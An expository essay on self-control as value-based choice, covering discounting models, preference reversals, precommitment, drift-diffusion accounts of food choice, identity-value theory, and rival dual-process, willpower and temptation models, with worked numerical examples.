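# Self-control as value-based choice, and what it means for agents that must resist temptation

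## What a self-control problem is

Self-control is the capacity to stick to a longer-term aim when something more attractive is within reach, as when someone trying to quit smoking turns down a cigarette or someone trying to save leaves money in the account. Researchers disagree about what an agent does when it exercises self-control. One influential account treats it as ordinary choice, in which the agent weighs its options and takes the one it values most at that moment. On rival accounts, the agent overrides an impulse, keeps to a rational plan, or strikes a bargain between its present and future choices.

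### The smaller reward now or the larger one later

Most formal work on self-control starts from a choice between a smaller, sooner reward and a larger, later one. In *Self-Control, Decision Theory, and Rationality*, Bermúdez describes the standard case using three moments. At the first, an agent resolves to wait for a large reward due at the third. At the second, it can abandon the plan and take a small reward immediately. The agent preferred the large reward when it made the resolution, but at the second moment, when it has to choose, it temporarily prefers the small one. The small reward has become a temptation, meaning an option that an agent prefers when it is at hand but did not prefer beforehand and usually does not endorse afterwards.

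This is odd because only the delay before each reward has changed. The rewards are the same, and the agent has learnt nothing new about them. The usual explanation is that people and animals value a reward less the longer they must wait for it, and that this loss of value follows a particular curve. A discount function describes how a reward's present value falls as its delay grows.

Take a choice between 50 units at some time T and 100 units a day and a half after T. An agent discounts hyperbolically if a reward of size A, at a delay of D days, has the present value

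V = A / (1 + kD)

where k measures the agent's impatience. Ainslie (2012), in *Pure Hyperbolic Discount Curves Predict “Eyes Open” Self-Control*, works with this form. Let k be 1 per day. Ten days before T, the smaller reward is worth 50/11, or 4.5, and the larger is worth 100/12.5, or 8.0, so the agent plans to wait. At T the smaller reward is worth its full 50 and the larger only 100/2.5, or 40, so the agent takes the 50. This is a preference reversal, a change of ranking that comes only from the two options drawing nearer in time.

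An exponential discounter uses a different rule. Each day of delay multiplies the value by the same fraction, δ:

V = A × δ^D

With δ at 0.7, a reward keeps 70 per cent of its value for each day of waiting, and this agent prefers the larger reward however far off the rewards are.

| Days before T | Hyperbolic: 50 units | Hyperbolic: 100 units | Exponential: 50 units | Exponential: 100 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
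| 10 | 4.5 | 8.0 | 1.4 | 1.7 |
| 2 | 16.7 | 22.2 | 24.5 | 28.7 |
| 0.5 | 33.3 | 33.3 | 41.8 | 49.0 |
| 0 | 50.0 | 40.0 | 50.0 | 58.6 |

The exponential ranking is stable because the distance to T cancels out. The larger reward is always worth 2 × 0.7^1.5, or about 1.17, times the smaller one, however far off T is. Under the hyperbolic rule, the same ratio falls from 1.76 ten days before T to 0.8 at T. An extra day and a half matters little when both rewards are at least ten days away, so the doubled reward is worth more, but at T the smaller reward is immediate and the extra delay outweighs the doubling.

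The economist Robert Strotz proved the general result in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (1955). He imagined a consumer who chooses the best plan for spreading a fixed stock over a period and can revise it later. The consumer's tastes and means don't change unexpectedly, but the discount function shifts forward with the present, so the consumer weighs the remaining dates afresh. The consumer will keep to the original plan only if the shift leaves the relative weights of those dates unchanged, and only an exponential discount function has this property. Strotz called this the harmony case. In this case, someone dividing her spending between 1957 and 1958 makes the same division in 1956 as she would in 1957.

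Strotz's result concerns discounting based on how far away an outcome is from the present. A person may also value a calendar date for its own sake, as Strotz might look forward to champagne on his birthday, and this extra weight does not change as the date approaches.

An agent can have stable preferences without being patient. An exponential discounter with δ = 0.6 values the 100 units at 46.5 when T arrives, so it prefers the 50. Ten days earlier, it also preferred the 50. An onlooker may think this agent short-sighted, but it never faces a temptation in the sense above, because it never wants to wait.

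Costs can produce reversals just as rewards do. In *Doing It Now or Later*, O'Donoghue and Rabin describe a choice between seven hours of unpleasant work on 1 April and eight hours on 15 April. They suppose that virtually everyone asked in February would choose the seven hours, but that on the morning of 1 April most people would put the work off. Their example appeals to the reader's own experience, but Ainslie says that experiments with animals, and with people who choose spontaneously rather than calculating, have largely confirmed the pattern that hyperbolic curves predict.

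O'Donoghue and Rabin use a simpler curve, which many economists prefer. They keep exponential discounting but also multiply the value of every delayed reward by a fraction, β. If β is 0.8 and δ is 0.7, the 100 units are worth 46.9 at T, less than the 50. At any earlier time, β reduces both values by the same proportion, and the larger reward is worth more. The preference therefore reverses abruptly when the smaller reward becomes immediate, whereas under the pure hyperbola it reverses half a day earlier. The two curves also differ at long delays, and the bargaining account of self-control depends on that difference.

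### Naive, sophisticated and resolute agents

How an agent responds to a coming preference reversal depends first on whether the agent foresees it. O'Donoghue and Rabin compare people who have the same preferences and differ only in their beliefs about what they will prefer in the future.

A naive agent fails to foresee the change. Ten days ahead, it plans to take the 100 units and expects to still want them at T, but when T comes it takes the 50. It may well make the same plan for the next occasion, like a smoker who keeps failing to quit and keeps predicting that he will have the willpower tomorrow.

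A sophisticated agent foresees that its preference will change and plans around it. Ten days ahead, it values the 50 units at 4.5 and the 100 at 8.0, but it knows it will take the 50 if nothing stops it. So it has a reason to use precommitment, which means removing or penalising a tempting option before it becomes attractive. A penalty of just over 10 units for taking the 50 would be enough, since the smaller reward would then be worth less than 40, the larger reward's value to the agent at T. The agent would also give up as much as 43 of its 100 units to secure the rest, because ten days ahead a guaranteed 57 units at the later date is worth slightly more to it than 50 at T. It has to commit more than half a day before T, because after that it prefers the 50 and has no wish to bind itself.

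The standard example of binding oneself in advance is Odysseus, who had his crew tie him to the mast before the ship reached the Sirens. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) gives a more ordinary example of a worker who always means to save for retirement but always spends the money, so she joins a scheme that deposits part of her pay automatically. The scheme penalises withdrawals and requires a month's notice from anyone who wants to leave. Strotz admitted to doing something similar on a small scale, taking his nine-month academic salary in twelve instalments even though he could have used the interest. He thought people do not bind themselves more often because they are uncertain about their future tastes and opportunities, and so will also give something up to keep their options open.

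A sophisticated agent that cannot bind itself can use what Strotz called consistent planning. It discards every plan it knows it will abandon and picks the best of the rest. In the example, the agent would count on the 50 from the start.

O'Donoghue and Rabin show that when the reward is immediate, sophisticated people, who foresee their own self-control problems, may give in sooner than naive people, who don't. Suppose a person can take a treat once in any of four weeks, that it is worth 4, 6, 9 and 14 units in successive weeks, and that she counts anything not immediate at half its value. If she is naive, she expects to wait for the 14, which she counts as 7. She therefore passes up the 4 and the 6, but takes the 9 in week three. If she is sophisticated, she knows she would take the 9 in week three, so in week two she would choose 6 now over half of 9. Knowing that too, in week one she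 chooses 4 now over half of 6, and ends up with five units less than if she were naive.

A resolute agent keeps to its earlier plan even though its preference has changed, without using a binding device or setting up a penalty. At T it turns down an option it values at 50 and waits for one it values at 40. Everyday talk of willpower seems to describe something like this, but such behavior fits badly with classical decision theory. As Bermúdez explains, the theory assumes that only an agent's present utilities bear on what it should now choose, and that earlier valuations matter only if the present ones reflect them. A resolute agent violates that assumption. Decision theorists have argued at length over whether such an agent is rational, but Bermúdez observes that they have said little about how an agent could be resolute.

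### What "rational" means in this debate

The oldest use of the word "rational" sets reason against impulse. Plato divided the soul into rational and irrational parts, and took self-control to be the victory of the rational part. Modern dual-process theories in psychology keep much of this picture but replace the parts of the soul with a slow, deliberate process and a fast, impulsive one. Calling a choice rational in this sense describes the process that produced it.

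Economists usually call an agent rational if its preferences are coherent and stable and it picks the option it ranks highest. The agent does not have to deliberate coolly. A creature of habit could meet this standard, and so could the exponential discounter that takes the 50 every time. Strotz also applied a weaker version of the standard, one moment at a time. He held that it is not rational to obey a plan merely because it was once the best, and that being at odds with one's later self is not obviously irrational, as long as one takes the conflict into account.

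Some philosophers, including Michael Bratman, David Gauthier and Edward McClennen, have defended a third idea, that rationality sometimes requires an agent to stick to a plan even when it now prefers something else. Gauthier and McClennen judge an act by whether it accords with the way of deliberating that best serves the agent's concerns. In the example, an agent that always takes whatever it now prefers collects 50 units, while one that sticks to plans it did well to adopt collects 100.

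The hyperbolic agent at T might take the 50 on impulse, or after calmly working out that 50 exceeds 40. Either way, it maximises its present valuation, but its valuations change over time and it breaks its plan. Asking whether this agent is rational could therefore mean at least three things: whether it reasons calmly, whether it maximises its present valuation, or whether its valuations and choices are consistent over time.

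The same ambiguity affects any attempt to contrast value-based choice with rational choice. In *Self-Control as Value-Based Choice*, Berkman, Hutcherson and colleagues (2017) argue that "there is nothing unique about self-control" and that the agent gives each option a subjective value and chooses the option with the highest value. But a perfect maximiser of stable preferences does that too. Socrates held a view of this kind in Plato's *Protagoras*. He denied that pleasure can overpower knowledge and attributed weak-willed behaviour to miscalculating pleasures and pains. On this view, self-control is a matter of measuring them correctly, and an agent who does so is both value-based and, in the economist's sense, rational.

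Berkman and colleagues reject the idea of a battle between a hot process and a cold one, which belongs to the first sense of the word. They leave open whether people who choose by value choose well, and describe the valuation as "not strictly rational" because it is subject to anomalies such as the discounting of delayed gains. This standard is stricter than the economist's, which allows discounting at a steady rate in the harmony case.

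How an agent arrives at its choice is therefore a separate question from whether resisting temptation is rational. Researchers can study how agents choose through experiments on behaviour and the brain. Whether resisting is rational depends on how much an agent's earlier plans and later regrets should count, which brain scans can't determine. A person could consistently believe both that the brain makes every decision by adding up values and that breaking a good resolution is irrational.

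A third question is how to build an agent that resists temptation. A designer has options that evolved humans lack, such as choosing the agent's discount function. In the 50/100 example, an agent with any constant δ above about 0.63 waits without needing willpower, because it is never tempted by the smaller reward. An agent with a lower δ is just as consistent, but it never waits.

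## The view that self-control is ordinary value-based choice

Berkman and colleagues define self-control as choosing a behaviour that serves a goal when the alternatives conflict with that goal. Their definition includes no special faculty or struggle. On this view, a dieter who orders a salad instead of a burger exercises self-control, and she chooses the same way she would between two salads. Such decisions tend to feel hard, but Berkman and colleagues see no sharp line between them and other decisions. Berkman and colleagues suspect that psychologists have mistaken a socially important label for a distinct mental process.

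The case for this view starts from the many ways a dieter can come to choose a salad over a burger. She might notice the tomatoes on top, think about the progress she is making, or look forward to her friends' approval. She might also have picked a restaurant that serves nothing unhealthy. She needn't inhibit anything in these cases, although dual-process theories usually explain self-control as a slow process inhibiting a fast one. A theory that says she chooses whatever she values most can explain all of them, because each one either makes the salad more attractive or removes the burger as an option.

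The view also requires fewer mechanisms than its rivals. *Identity and Self-Control* (O'Leary, Uusberg and Gross, 2017) compares a shopper choosing between two candy bars with one choosing between chips and carrots. Nobody explains the candy-bar choice by an inner controller that overrides an urge. If the same process can lead the second shopper to choose carrots when health matters enough to them, a controller is unnecessary, and theorists don't have to explain how the controller makes its own decisions.

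There is some evidence that people with good self-control value things differently to begin with. *How Does Self-Control Promote Health Behaviors?* describes work by Hagger and colleagues on six datasets covering ten health behaviours. They found that people's self-control predicted their attitudes to the behaviour, the social norms they perceived and how able they felt to carry it out. These appraisals helped to explain the link between self-control and people's intentions. That fits the value-based view, but the data are correlational, and the same work treats valuation as one of five possible routes from self-control to healthy behaviour.

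### Adding up a burger and a salad

Subjective value (SV) is the worth of an option to the chooser at the moment of choice, on one common scale. Berkman and colleagues calculate it as a weighted sum:

SV = w₁ × attribute₁ + w₂ × attribute₂ + …

An attribute is any feature that matters to the choice, such as taste, price, effort or other people's approval. Its weight, w, is how much it counts, and this can differ between people, between situations and from one moment to the next.

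Suppose the dieter rates the burger 9 for taste and −6 for health, and the salad 4 for taste and 6 for health. If taste has a weight of 1 and health a weight of w, the burger is worth 9 − 6w and the salad 4 + 6w. The dieter therefore switches from the burger to the salad when w rises above 5/12, or about 0.42.

| Weight on health | Burger | Salad | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.0 | 4.0 | Burger |
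| 0.2 | 7.8 | 5.2 | Burger |
| 5/12 | 6.5 | 6.5 | Tie |
| 0.6 | 5.4 | 7.6 | Salad |

The burger scores 9 for taste in every row. The dieter who orders the salad would still enjoy the burger more, but she values the salad more overall. Other changes affect how much weight she must give health before she chooses the salad. If the tomatoes raise the salad's taste from 4 to 6, a health weight of just over 0.25 is enough. If instead the salad bar is across town and the trip subtracts 3 from the salad's value, the weight has to exceed 0.67.

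The model also covers choices between a smaller reward now and a larger one later. Delay shrinks the value of future rewards before the chooser adds anything up, as it did for the hyperbolic agent. Berkman and colleagues give this as an example of how valuation is "not strictly rational". From it they predict that people will show more self-control when a goal seems closer in time. They also discuss the endowment effect, the tendency to overvalue what one already owns, and predict that people will show more self-control when they feel that a goal belongs to them.

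### How evidence accumulates

A weighted sum with fixed weights always gives the same answer, but a dieter may order the salad on Monday and the burger on Tuesday. Berkman and colleagues therefore add a second component, evidence accumulation, in which noisy value signals add up over time until one option reaches a threshold. Psychologists use the same kind of model, often called a drift diffusion model, for decisions about perception and memory.

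Hutcherson, Tusche and Kable (2022), in *Evidence accumulation, not ‘self-control’, explains dorsolateral prefrontal activation during normative choice*, write the process as a running total, E:

Eₜ = Eₜ₋₁ + Σ wᵢ(xᵢ₁ − xᵢ₂) + C + εₜ

At each moment, the chooser takes the difference between the two options' values on each attribute (xᵢ₁ and xᵢ₂), multiplies it by the attribute's weight and adds up the results. The chooser then adds this sum, a constant bias towards one option (C) and random noise (ε) to the running total. The chooser takes one option if the total reaches an upper bound and the other if it reaches a lower bound. The response time is the time taken to reach a bound plus a constant for seeing the options and moving a hand.

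Let the dieter's health weight be 0.5, so that the salad is worth 7 and the burger 6. Suppose that this difference makes the total drift towards the salad at an average rate of v = 0.5, that the noise has size s = 1, that C is zero, and that the bounds lie at plus and minus a. In the continuous version of the model, the better option wins with probability

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−2va/s²))

The dieter orders the salad 73 per cent of the time with the nearer bounds (a = 1) and 88 per cent with the farther ones (a = 2). She values the salad more on every occasion, but still orders the burger the other 27 or 12 per cent of the time. She has the same goal and the same weights when she lapses as when she succeeds, so some lapses can happen without a failure of control.

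The dieter takes longer to choose more accurately. The average time to reach a bound is (a/v) × tanh(va/s²), which is 0.9 time units at a = 1 and 3.0 at a = 2. At a = 2 she is slower only because she waits for more evidence, though an onlooker might conclude that a slow, deliberate system had intervened. A smaller difference in value also slows her down. With a drift of 0.1 and a = 2, she takes 3.9 time units on average and picks the better option only 60 per cent of the time.

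A common argument for a separate control process is that resisting temptation takes longer than giving in. *Developmental Changes in Food Perception and Preference* reports that participants resisted on about a third of food choices, and that successful choices took 0.14 seconds longer than failures. An override might take that extra time, but Hutcherson and colleagues got the same pattern from simulations without one. They simulated choices between 49 pairings of foods with different weights on taste and health, and looked at the pairings where one food was tastier and the other healthier. Healthy choices were slower when taste had the greater weight, and unhealthy choices were slower when health did. Someone who cares mostly about taste will usually pick the healthy food only when the two options are almost equal in value, and those choices take the longest.

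### Attention, time pressure and late information

Attention affects which options people consider and how much weight they give each attribute. Hutcherson and colleagues estimated the size of the second effect from the choices of 113 people, who rated foods for taste and health and then chose between each food and a neutral one. When people responded naturally, the average weight was 0.0058 on taste and 0.0005 on health. When the experimenters asked them to focus on health, the weight on taste fell to 0.0027 and the weight on health rose to 0.0042. The weight on health therefore rose from about a twelfth of the weight on taste to about one and a half times it. The burger-and-salad choice flips when this ratio is 5/12, which lies between the two. The researchers inferred these weights from the choices, so the figures describe how behaviour changed but don't independently confirm that people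 choose by adding up weighted attributes.

Attributes may also enter the decision at different times. *Minding One's Reach (To Eat)* reviews an experiment in which Sullivan and colleagues recorded the path of the computer mouse as adults chose between pairs of foods. Taste began to affect the path about 195 milliseconds earlier than health did. Lim and colleagues later found a smaller gap when calorie information appeared beside the food.

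A head start of this size can change what the dieter eats. If her weight on health is 0.6, taste favours the burger by 5 and health favours the salad by 7.2, so the salad is better by 2.2. Suppose there is no noise, evidence builds at these rates per second, and health enters 0.2 seconds late. During the delay, the total moves 1.0 towards the burger. If the bounds are at 0.8, she chooses the burger after 0.16 seconds, before health enters. If they are at 1.5, the total reverses and reaches the salad's bound after about 1.3 seconds. If she must pick whichever option is ahead at half a second, she picks the burger, because the salad doesn't take the lead until about 0.65 seconds.

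An agent can also consider health before taste. In simulations from *Negative affect influences the computations underlying food choice in bulimia nervosa*, such an agent first moves towards rejecting a high-fat food, then towards accepting it once taste enters the decision.

Dual-process theories also predict less healthy eating under time pressure, because they hold that the slow process has no time to act. The value-based account makes a more distinctive prediction if, as Berkman and colleagues suggest, people consider the more salient attribute first. Making health salient should then help most when time is short. *A value accumulation account of unhealthy food choices* (Köster, Buabang and colleagues, 2023) reports two preregistered tests of this prediction, one in a laboratory with 161 participants and one online with 318. Participants first rated foods for health, taste or both, which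 was meant to make the rated attributes salient. They then chose between a healthy food and a tasty one. In the laboratory they had between 0.4 and 2 seconds to respond. Online they had to respond either within one second or between two and three seconds after the foods appeared.

In both experiments, people who cared more about health chose healthy food more often, and rating foods for health beforehand increased healthy choices (from 16 per cent to 27 per cent online). This effect was no larger when people had to hurry, so the prediction about order failed. People also chose healthy food more often when they had less time (22 per cent against 17 per cent online), which is the reverse of what dual-process theories predict.

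Köster and colleagues explain this within the value-based account. Most participants preferred the tasty food, and haste may have made them worse at acting on that preference. The formula for P gives the same result. If the drift of 0.5 runs towards the burger, lowering a from 2 to 1 raises the chance of picking the salad from 12 to 27 per cent. Köster and colleagues also point out that a second may have been long enough to consider both taste and health. These suggestions are reasonable, but they let the account explain both worse and better eating under time pressure. Eating may get worse because health is considered too late to affect the choice, or better because a hurried person picks the tasty food less consistently.

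### Why resisting feels like a struggle

Most people would say that resisting a burger feels like being pulled in two directions, and dual-process theories treat that feeling as largely accurate. Berkman and colleagues explain it by shifts of attention. When a dieter looks at the burger, its value rises, and when she thinks about the salad, the salad's value rises. She feels torn because each option seems better in turn, even though she is making a single running comparison. Moral overtones may add to the feeling, since one option seems virtuous and the other shameful.

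The model treats effort as another attribute, with a negative value. If turning her mind away from the burger has a value of −2 for the dieter, the salad is worth 2 + 6w, and she chooses it only if the weight on health exceeds 7/12. Kool, McGuire and colleagues (2013), in *Neural and Behavioral Evidence for an Intrinsic Cost of Self-Control*, provide some support for treating effort this way, since people who strongly avoid mental effort also tend to have poor self-control. Berkman and colleagues reject the older idea that self-control uses up a physical resource. They note that moving from a dull task to an exciting one can feel refreshing even after long exertion, which would be surprising if the person had run out of such a resource. They suggest that the feeling of effort may partly reflect the value of whatever else one could be doing.

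On this view, a person also chooses whether to make an effort. Werner and Berkman (2024) develop this idea by dividing self-control into a repeating cycle of identification, selection, implementation and monitoring. They link each stage to a decision that the person may or may not make consciously. At the identification stage, the dieter decides whether to regulate her desire for the burger.

A feeling of inner conflict is weak evidence for two competing systems, because a single process could also produce it. The feeling also gives no reason to believe in a single process, since two competing systems would presumably feel much the same.

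### Identity as a source of value

If self-control depends on attributes and their weights, one way to improve it is to find an attribute that reliably favours long-term goals. Berkman, Livingston and Kahn (2017), in *Finding the “self” in self-regulation*, propose identity, by which they mean a fairly stable picture of oneself that includes core values, group memberships, long-term goals and important past experiences. In their identity-value model, people are more likely to achieve goals that fit this picture because those goals have a higher subjective value.

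Suppose the dieter sees herself as a healthy eater, and the salad earns an extra 3 points for fitting that self-image. The salad is now worth 7 + 6w, and the tipping point drops from 5/12 to 1/6. With a health weight of 0.3, she now chooses the salad, by 8.8 to 7.2, when previously she would have chosen the burger, by 7.2 to 5.8. Her choice changes even though she cares no more about health and likes burgers as much as before. Identity tends to favour the long-term option because people more often build their self-image around being healthy than around wanting something sweet.

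The practical advice is to connect a goal with the person's sense of self, and to bring that connection to mind when she chooses. The SAN Lab, Berkman's laboratory at the University of Oregon, has described trials that vary how relevant healthy eating is to participants' sense of self and then measure what they eat. The broader value-based model suggests other interventions, such as training people to pay attention to health or helping them pursue a goal for their own reasons, since people seem to value freely adopted goals more. Dual-process theories imply a greater focus on strengthening inhibition, but the SAN Lab's own results with that method are discouraging. Participants who practised an inhibition task got better at it, but the change the researchers saw in the brain did not carry over to other kinds of inhibition.

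It is uncertain whether appeals to identity work well in practice. The best-known test outside diet research examined whether asking people about "being a voter" instead of "voting" would increase turnout. *Identity-based voter turnout* reports that attempts to replicate this effect have had mixed results.

Another worry is theoretical. The model needs identity to be fairly stable, but Oyserman et al. (2017), in *An identity based motivation framework for self regulation*, argue that this stability is a "useful illusion". The dieter may think of herself as a healthy eater at the gym but as a generous host at a barbecue, where her identity might add a lot of value to the burger and none to the salad. O'Leary and colleagues are more sympathetic, but object that the model doesn't specify all the ways identity affects the accumulation of value, or how identity's effects compare with those of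 other self-control strategies.

In *The Identity-Value Model of Self-Regulation*, a reply to their commentators, Berkman, Livingston and Kahn predict that a low-level prompt relevant to identity will change behaviour more than an abstract, high-level prompt that isn't. This tests their model against some researchers' view that abstract thinking is what improves self-control. If the high-level prompt did as well or better, identity would not be the special source of value that the model takes it to be.

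### The flexibility objection

Berkman and colleagues raise the main objection to their own view. Their model allows for many attributes, whose weights can change at any moment, and they concede that this makes behaviour hard to predict. The dieter's weight on health must have been above 5/12 if she orders the salad and below 5/12 if she orders the burger. If she alternates, the weight changed or noise affected her choices. Even if she picked something worse for both taste and health, a theorist could explain it by adding an attribute such as novelty or loyalty to a friend. If theorists can choose attributes and weights after the fact, they can make the theory fit any behaviour, so its fit is no evidence that it is true. Berkman and colleagues ask for a systematic taxonomy of the sources of value, which would at least limit what a theorist can add.

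The model becomes testable when researchers fix some of these quantities beforehand. For example, they could have the dieter rate every food before she chooses, and treat taste and health as the only attributes. If she usually prefers the salad to the burger, her weight on health is above 5/12. They then offer her a choice between a pizza that she rated 8 for taste and −3 for health and a soup that she rated 5 for both. The model predicts that she will usually choose the soup, because the soup has the higher value at any weight above 3/8, which is less than 5/12. If she reliably chooses the salad over the burger but the pizza over the soup, no single weight can explain both choices, and this version of the model is wrong. A defender could reply that her weight on health dropped when the pizza appeared, but would need evidence for the drop other than her choice of the pizza.

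This kind of test requires weights that stay reasonably steady. *Healthy decisions in the cued-attribute food choice paradigm have high test-retest reliability* provides some evidence that average weights do. When people chose naturally in five separate sessions, the average weight on taste stayed between 0.69 and 0.89, and that on health between −0.13 and 0.05. Individual weights can move in opposite directions without changing the average, so a test on one dieter would still need repeated measurements of her.

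Response times constrain the model further. A typical version, in *Alpha oscillations and event-related potentials reflect distinct dynamics of attribute construction*, has six adjustable parameters, including the two weights, the threshold and a starting bias towards one response. Six parameters could easily fit a handful of choices, but the same values must also reproduce how long the choices took. A researcher who lowers the threshold to explain more lapses must therefore predict faster responses as well. Hutcherson and colleagues also derived a prediction about prefrontal activity that was the opposite of the usual control account's, and they report that brain scans largely supported it.

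Each of these tests applies to a particular version of the model. When the prediction about the order of attributes failed, Köster and colleagues called the evidence on order inconclusive and kept the idea that people weigh outcomes by value. That was a sensible response to their data, but it shows that the general thesis that nothing is unique about self-control is much harder to refute than a particular version of the model.

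Berkman's own laboratory, the SAN Lab, has described a case that seems to conflict with the thesis. It writes that a smoker's desire to quit might far outweigh his desire to smoke, but that he still won't stop unless he has the capacity to do so. Taken literally, this means that a smoker who lacks the capacity acts against what he values most. A defender could say that, for him, quitting would take so much effort that smoking is the more valuable option after all. To show this without begging the question, researchers would have to measure that effort before he lights up, in a way that doesn't depend on whether he does.

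The model also explains little about where the weights come from. Berkman and colleagues accept that cognitive control (the processes that steer attention and action towards a goal) can influence valuation, but say that when and how it does so is unknown. O'Leary and colleagues propose that a conflict between goals can activate a higher-level goal, such as being healthy, which then strengthens the goal of eating well and weakens the goal of enjoying the taste. If they are right, the dieter still chooses the option with the highest weighted sum, but only after the conflict has triggered a change in the weights.

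## The view that control is a distinct process that overrides impulses

Many psychologists would explain the dieter's choice of salad differently. On their view, the sight of the burger sets off an urge to eat it, and she orders the salad only if a separate process stops her from acting on that urge. *Can we have a second helping?*, a 2022 replication of a brain-imaging study, describes the traditional version, in which she must first notice that the burger conflicts with her goal and then inhibit the urge through conscious effort. Theorists in this tradition disagree about what limits the process and what sets it off.

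### Hot and cool systems

In 1999 Janet Metcalfe and Walter Mischel proposed that two systems compete to control behaviour. The hot system reacts quickly and emotionally to whatever is in front of a person, and produces the urge to grab the burger. The cool system is slower and involves little emotion. It holds what the dieter knows about burgers and her plans for next month. The systems are linked, so cool thoughts can dampen a hot reaction or be overwhelmed by it.

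Metcalfe and Mischel drew on Mischel's experiments with young children, who could have a small treat immediately or a better one if they waited. Children waited longer when the experimenter covered the treats, or when they imagined marshmallows as clouds instead of thinking about the taste. Neither change affects the size of the reward, so Metcalfe and Mischel attributed the longer waits to a less active hot system. They also held that the cool system develops later in childhood and that severe stress weakens it, which would explain why small children and very stressed adults tend to act on impulse. But a value-based theorist could equally say that imagining clouds reduces the weight children give to taste.

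In a related 2009 account by Wilhelm Hofmann, Malte Friese and Fritz Strack, impulses come from learned associations, such as one between chocolate and pleasure, while a reflective system works with beliefs and standards, such as a resolution to diet. Either system can prompt an action, but the reflective one needs attention and working memory, so alcohol or a distracting task weakens it and leaves the impulse intact.

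If this account is right, people's gut reactions to chocolate should predict how much they eat when they are distracted or tired, and their dieting standards should predict it when they are fresh. Researchers can test this by measuring gut reactions and dieting standards separately. Hofmann and other colleagues had reported this pattern in an earlier experiment with sweets, in which some participants first had to suppress their emotions. But the pattern doesn't require two systems. In the burger-and-salad example, a distraction that cut the weight on health from 0.6 to 0.2 would also move the dieter from the salad to the burger.

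*Self-Control in Cyberspace* (Lyngs, Binns and colleagues, 2019) describes the mechanism in more detail, using the example of people who want to spend less time on their phones. It treats behaviour as a competition between action schemas, which are control units for action sequences as simple as grasping or as complex as making tea. The most strongly activated schema determines what the person does. A notification activates the schema for checking the phone through habit, which belongs to the fast, automatic System 1. System 2, which is slow, conscious and limited in capacity, can activate a competing schema for a goal such as listening to a friend, but only while the goal is in working memory. A person can therefore lapse simply because she has forgotten her goal.

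Lyngs and colleagues also use "self-control" more narrowly than Berkman and colleagues do. For Lyngs and colleagues, someone who turns her phone face-down out of habit is regulating herself, but she exercises self-control only when she feels an urge to flip it over and consciously suppresses that urge. Berkman and colleagues' definition doesn't require her to suppress anything.

### Willpower as a limited resource

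A theory of overriding needs to explain why people who can override an impulse often don't. From the late 1990s, Roy Baumeister, Mark Muraven and others argued that self-control uses a limited resource, which Inzlicht, Berkman and Elkins Brown (2015) describe as a kind of fuel for the will. On this account, known as the strength model, refusing cake and hiding anger use the same resource because both involve inhibiting an urge. Using some of it for one task leaves less for the next, much as a muscle tires with use.

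Researchers usually test this by giving people two tasks in a row. If the first one demands self-control, participants should do worse on the second, even if the tasks have little else in common. Psychologists call this drop in performance ego depletion. Many early experiments reported it, but large replications have cast doubt on it.

*Attentional and motivational mechanisms of self control* also notes that nobody has identified the resource, and that glucose, the best-known candidate, is implausible because the amounts involved are tiny compared with what the brain has available. When researchers offer a reward for the second task, people who have just exercised self-control do as well on it as people who haven't, which would be hard to do if they had run out of the resource.

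A defender can reply that people keep some fuel in reserve and use it when enough is at stake. That is possible, but it means that the tired dieter who orders the burger could have resisted, and that her reasons for saving her strength explain most of her choice. Inzlicht and colleagues explain depletion without any fuel. They attribute it to a valuation process that changes as people exert effort, so that a person who has just worked hard at one thing becomes less willing to work hard at another.

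### Planners, doers and the cost of temptation

Economists have their own versions of the divided agent. In Richard Thaler and Hersh Shefrin's 1981 model, a far-sighted planner cares about lifetime satisfaction, while a series of doers each care only about the present. Thaler and Shefrin compared the planner to the owner of a firm, who can't make every decision but can influence the people who do. To stop a doer from spending everything, the planner can change the doer's incentives, for instance by making overspending feel bad, or limit what the doer can spend, for instance by putting money into a pension.

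In 2006 Drew Fudenberg and David Levine turned a similar idea into a model in which one patient, long-run self faces a sequence of short-run selves. The long-run self can restrain a short-run self, but doing so reduces utility by an amount that depends on how much immediate pleasure the short-run self gives up. Suppose the choice is between 50 units now and 100 later, the long-run self values the later reward at 90, and restraint reduces utility by γ times the immediate reward forgone. Waiting is then worth 90 − 50γ, which exceeds 50 only if γ is below 0.8, so the agent waits only in that case.

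If γ is 0.9, the agent takes the 50, because waiting is worth only 45. A week earlier, the agent would have chosen the 100, because neither reward was immediate and choosing in advance required no self-control. This preference reversal occurs because resisting reduces the value of waiting only when the temptation is at hand. It doesn't come from hyperbolic discounting, since the long-run self can discount at a steady rate.

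Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer had removed the separate selves in a model of 2001. Their agent has one stable set of preferences, but these are preferences over menus, meaning the sets of options from which it will later choose. The value of a menu A is

U(A) = max [u(x) + v(x)] − max v(y)

where x and y can each be any option on the menu. The first function, u, is an option's value to someone who has nothing else to choose from, and v is how tempting it is. The final term is the pull of the most tempting thing on the menu, whether or not the agent chooses it.

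Suppose that u is 10 for the salad and 4 for the burger, and that v is 2 for the salad and 6 for the burger. A restaurant that serves only salad is worth 10 + 2 − 2, or 10. At a restaurant that serves both, u + v is 12 for the salad and 10 for the burger, so the dieter orders the salad. But we subtract the burger's v because it is the more tempting meal, so this restaurant is worth only 12 − 6, or 6. She eats the same meal in both places, but would give up as much as 4 units to eat it where the burger isn't on the menu.

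| Menu | Value if the burger's pull is 6 | Value if the burger's pull is 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Salad only | 10 | 10 |
| Burger only | 4 | 4 |
| Both | 6 (orders the salad) | 4 (orders the burger) |

An ordinary chooser would never pay to shrink the menu, because she can ignore whatever she doesn't want. A sophisticated agent with changing preferences might pay, but only if she expected to give in. If resisting were painless, the larger menu would be worth 10 to her if she expected to resist and 4 if she didn't. A value of 6 could therefore mean that she expects to resist and to find it unpleasant, or that she finds resisting painless but expects to manage it only a third of the time. To tell which, a researcher would also need to see what she orders.

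In the formula, the dieter at the table picks the option with the highest sum of u and v, and this does not require separate selves. The salad's value can also be written as 10 minus a self-control cost of 4, which is how Berkman and colleagues treat effort. Paying to avoid a temptation shows that resisting has a cost, but not that a separate process does the resisting.

Benhabib and Bisin (2005), in *Modeling internal commitment mechanisms and self-control*, do build in a separate process. They object that economists who describe choice over time as a game between successive selves leave agents with no internal means of sticking to a plan. In their model, an automatic process pushes the agent to spend cᴵ now, while a controlled process keeps the planned amount, c*, in mind. Control wins if

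U(c*) − U(cᴵ) + δ[U(w − c*) − U(w − cᴵ)] > b

where w is the agent's wealth and b is the cost of keeping attention on the plan. The left-hand side measures how much the agent would regret giving in.

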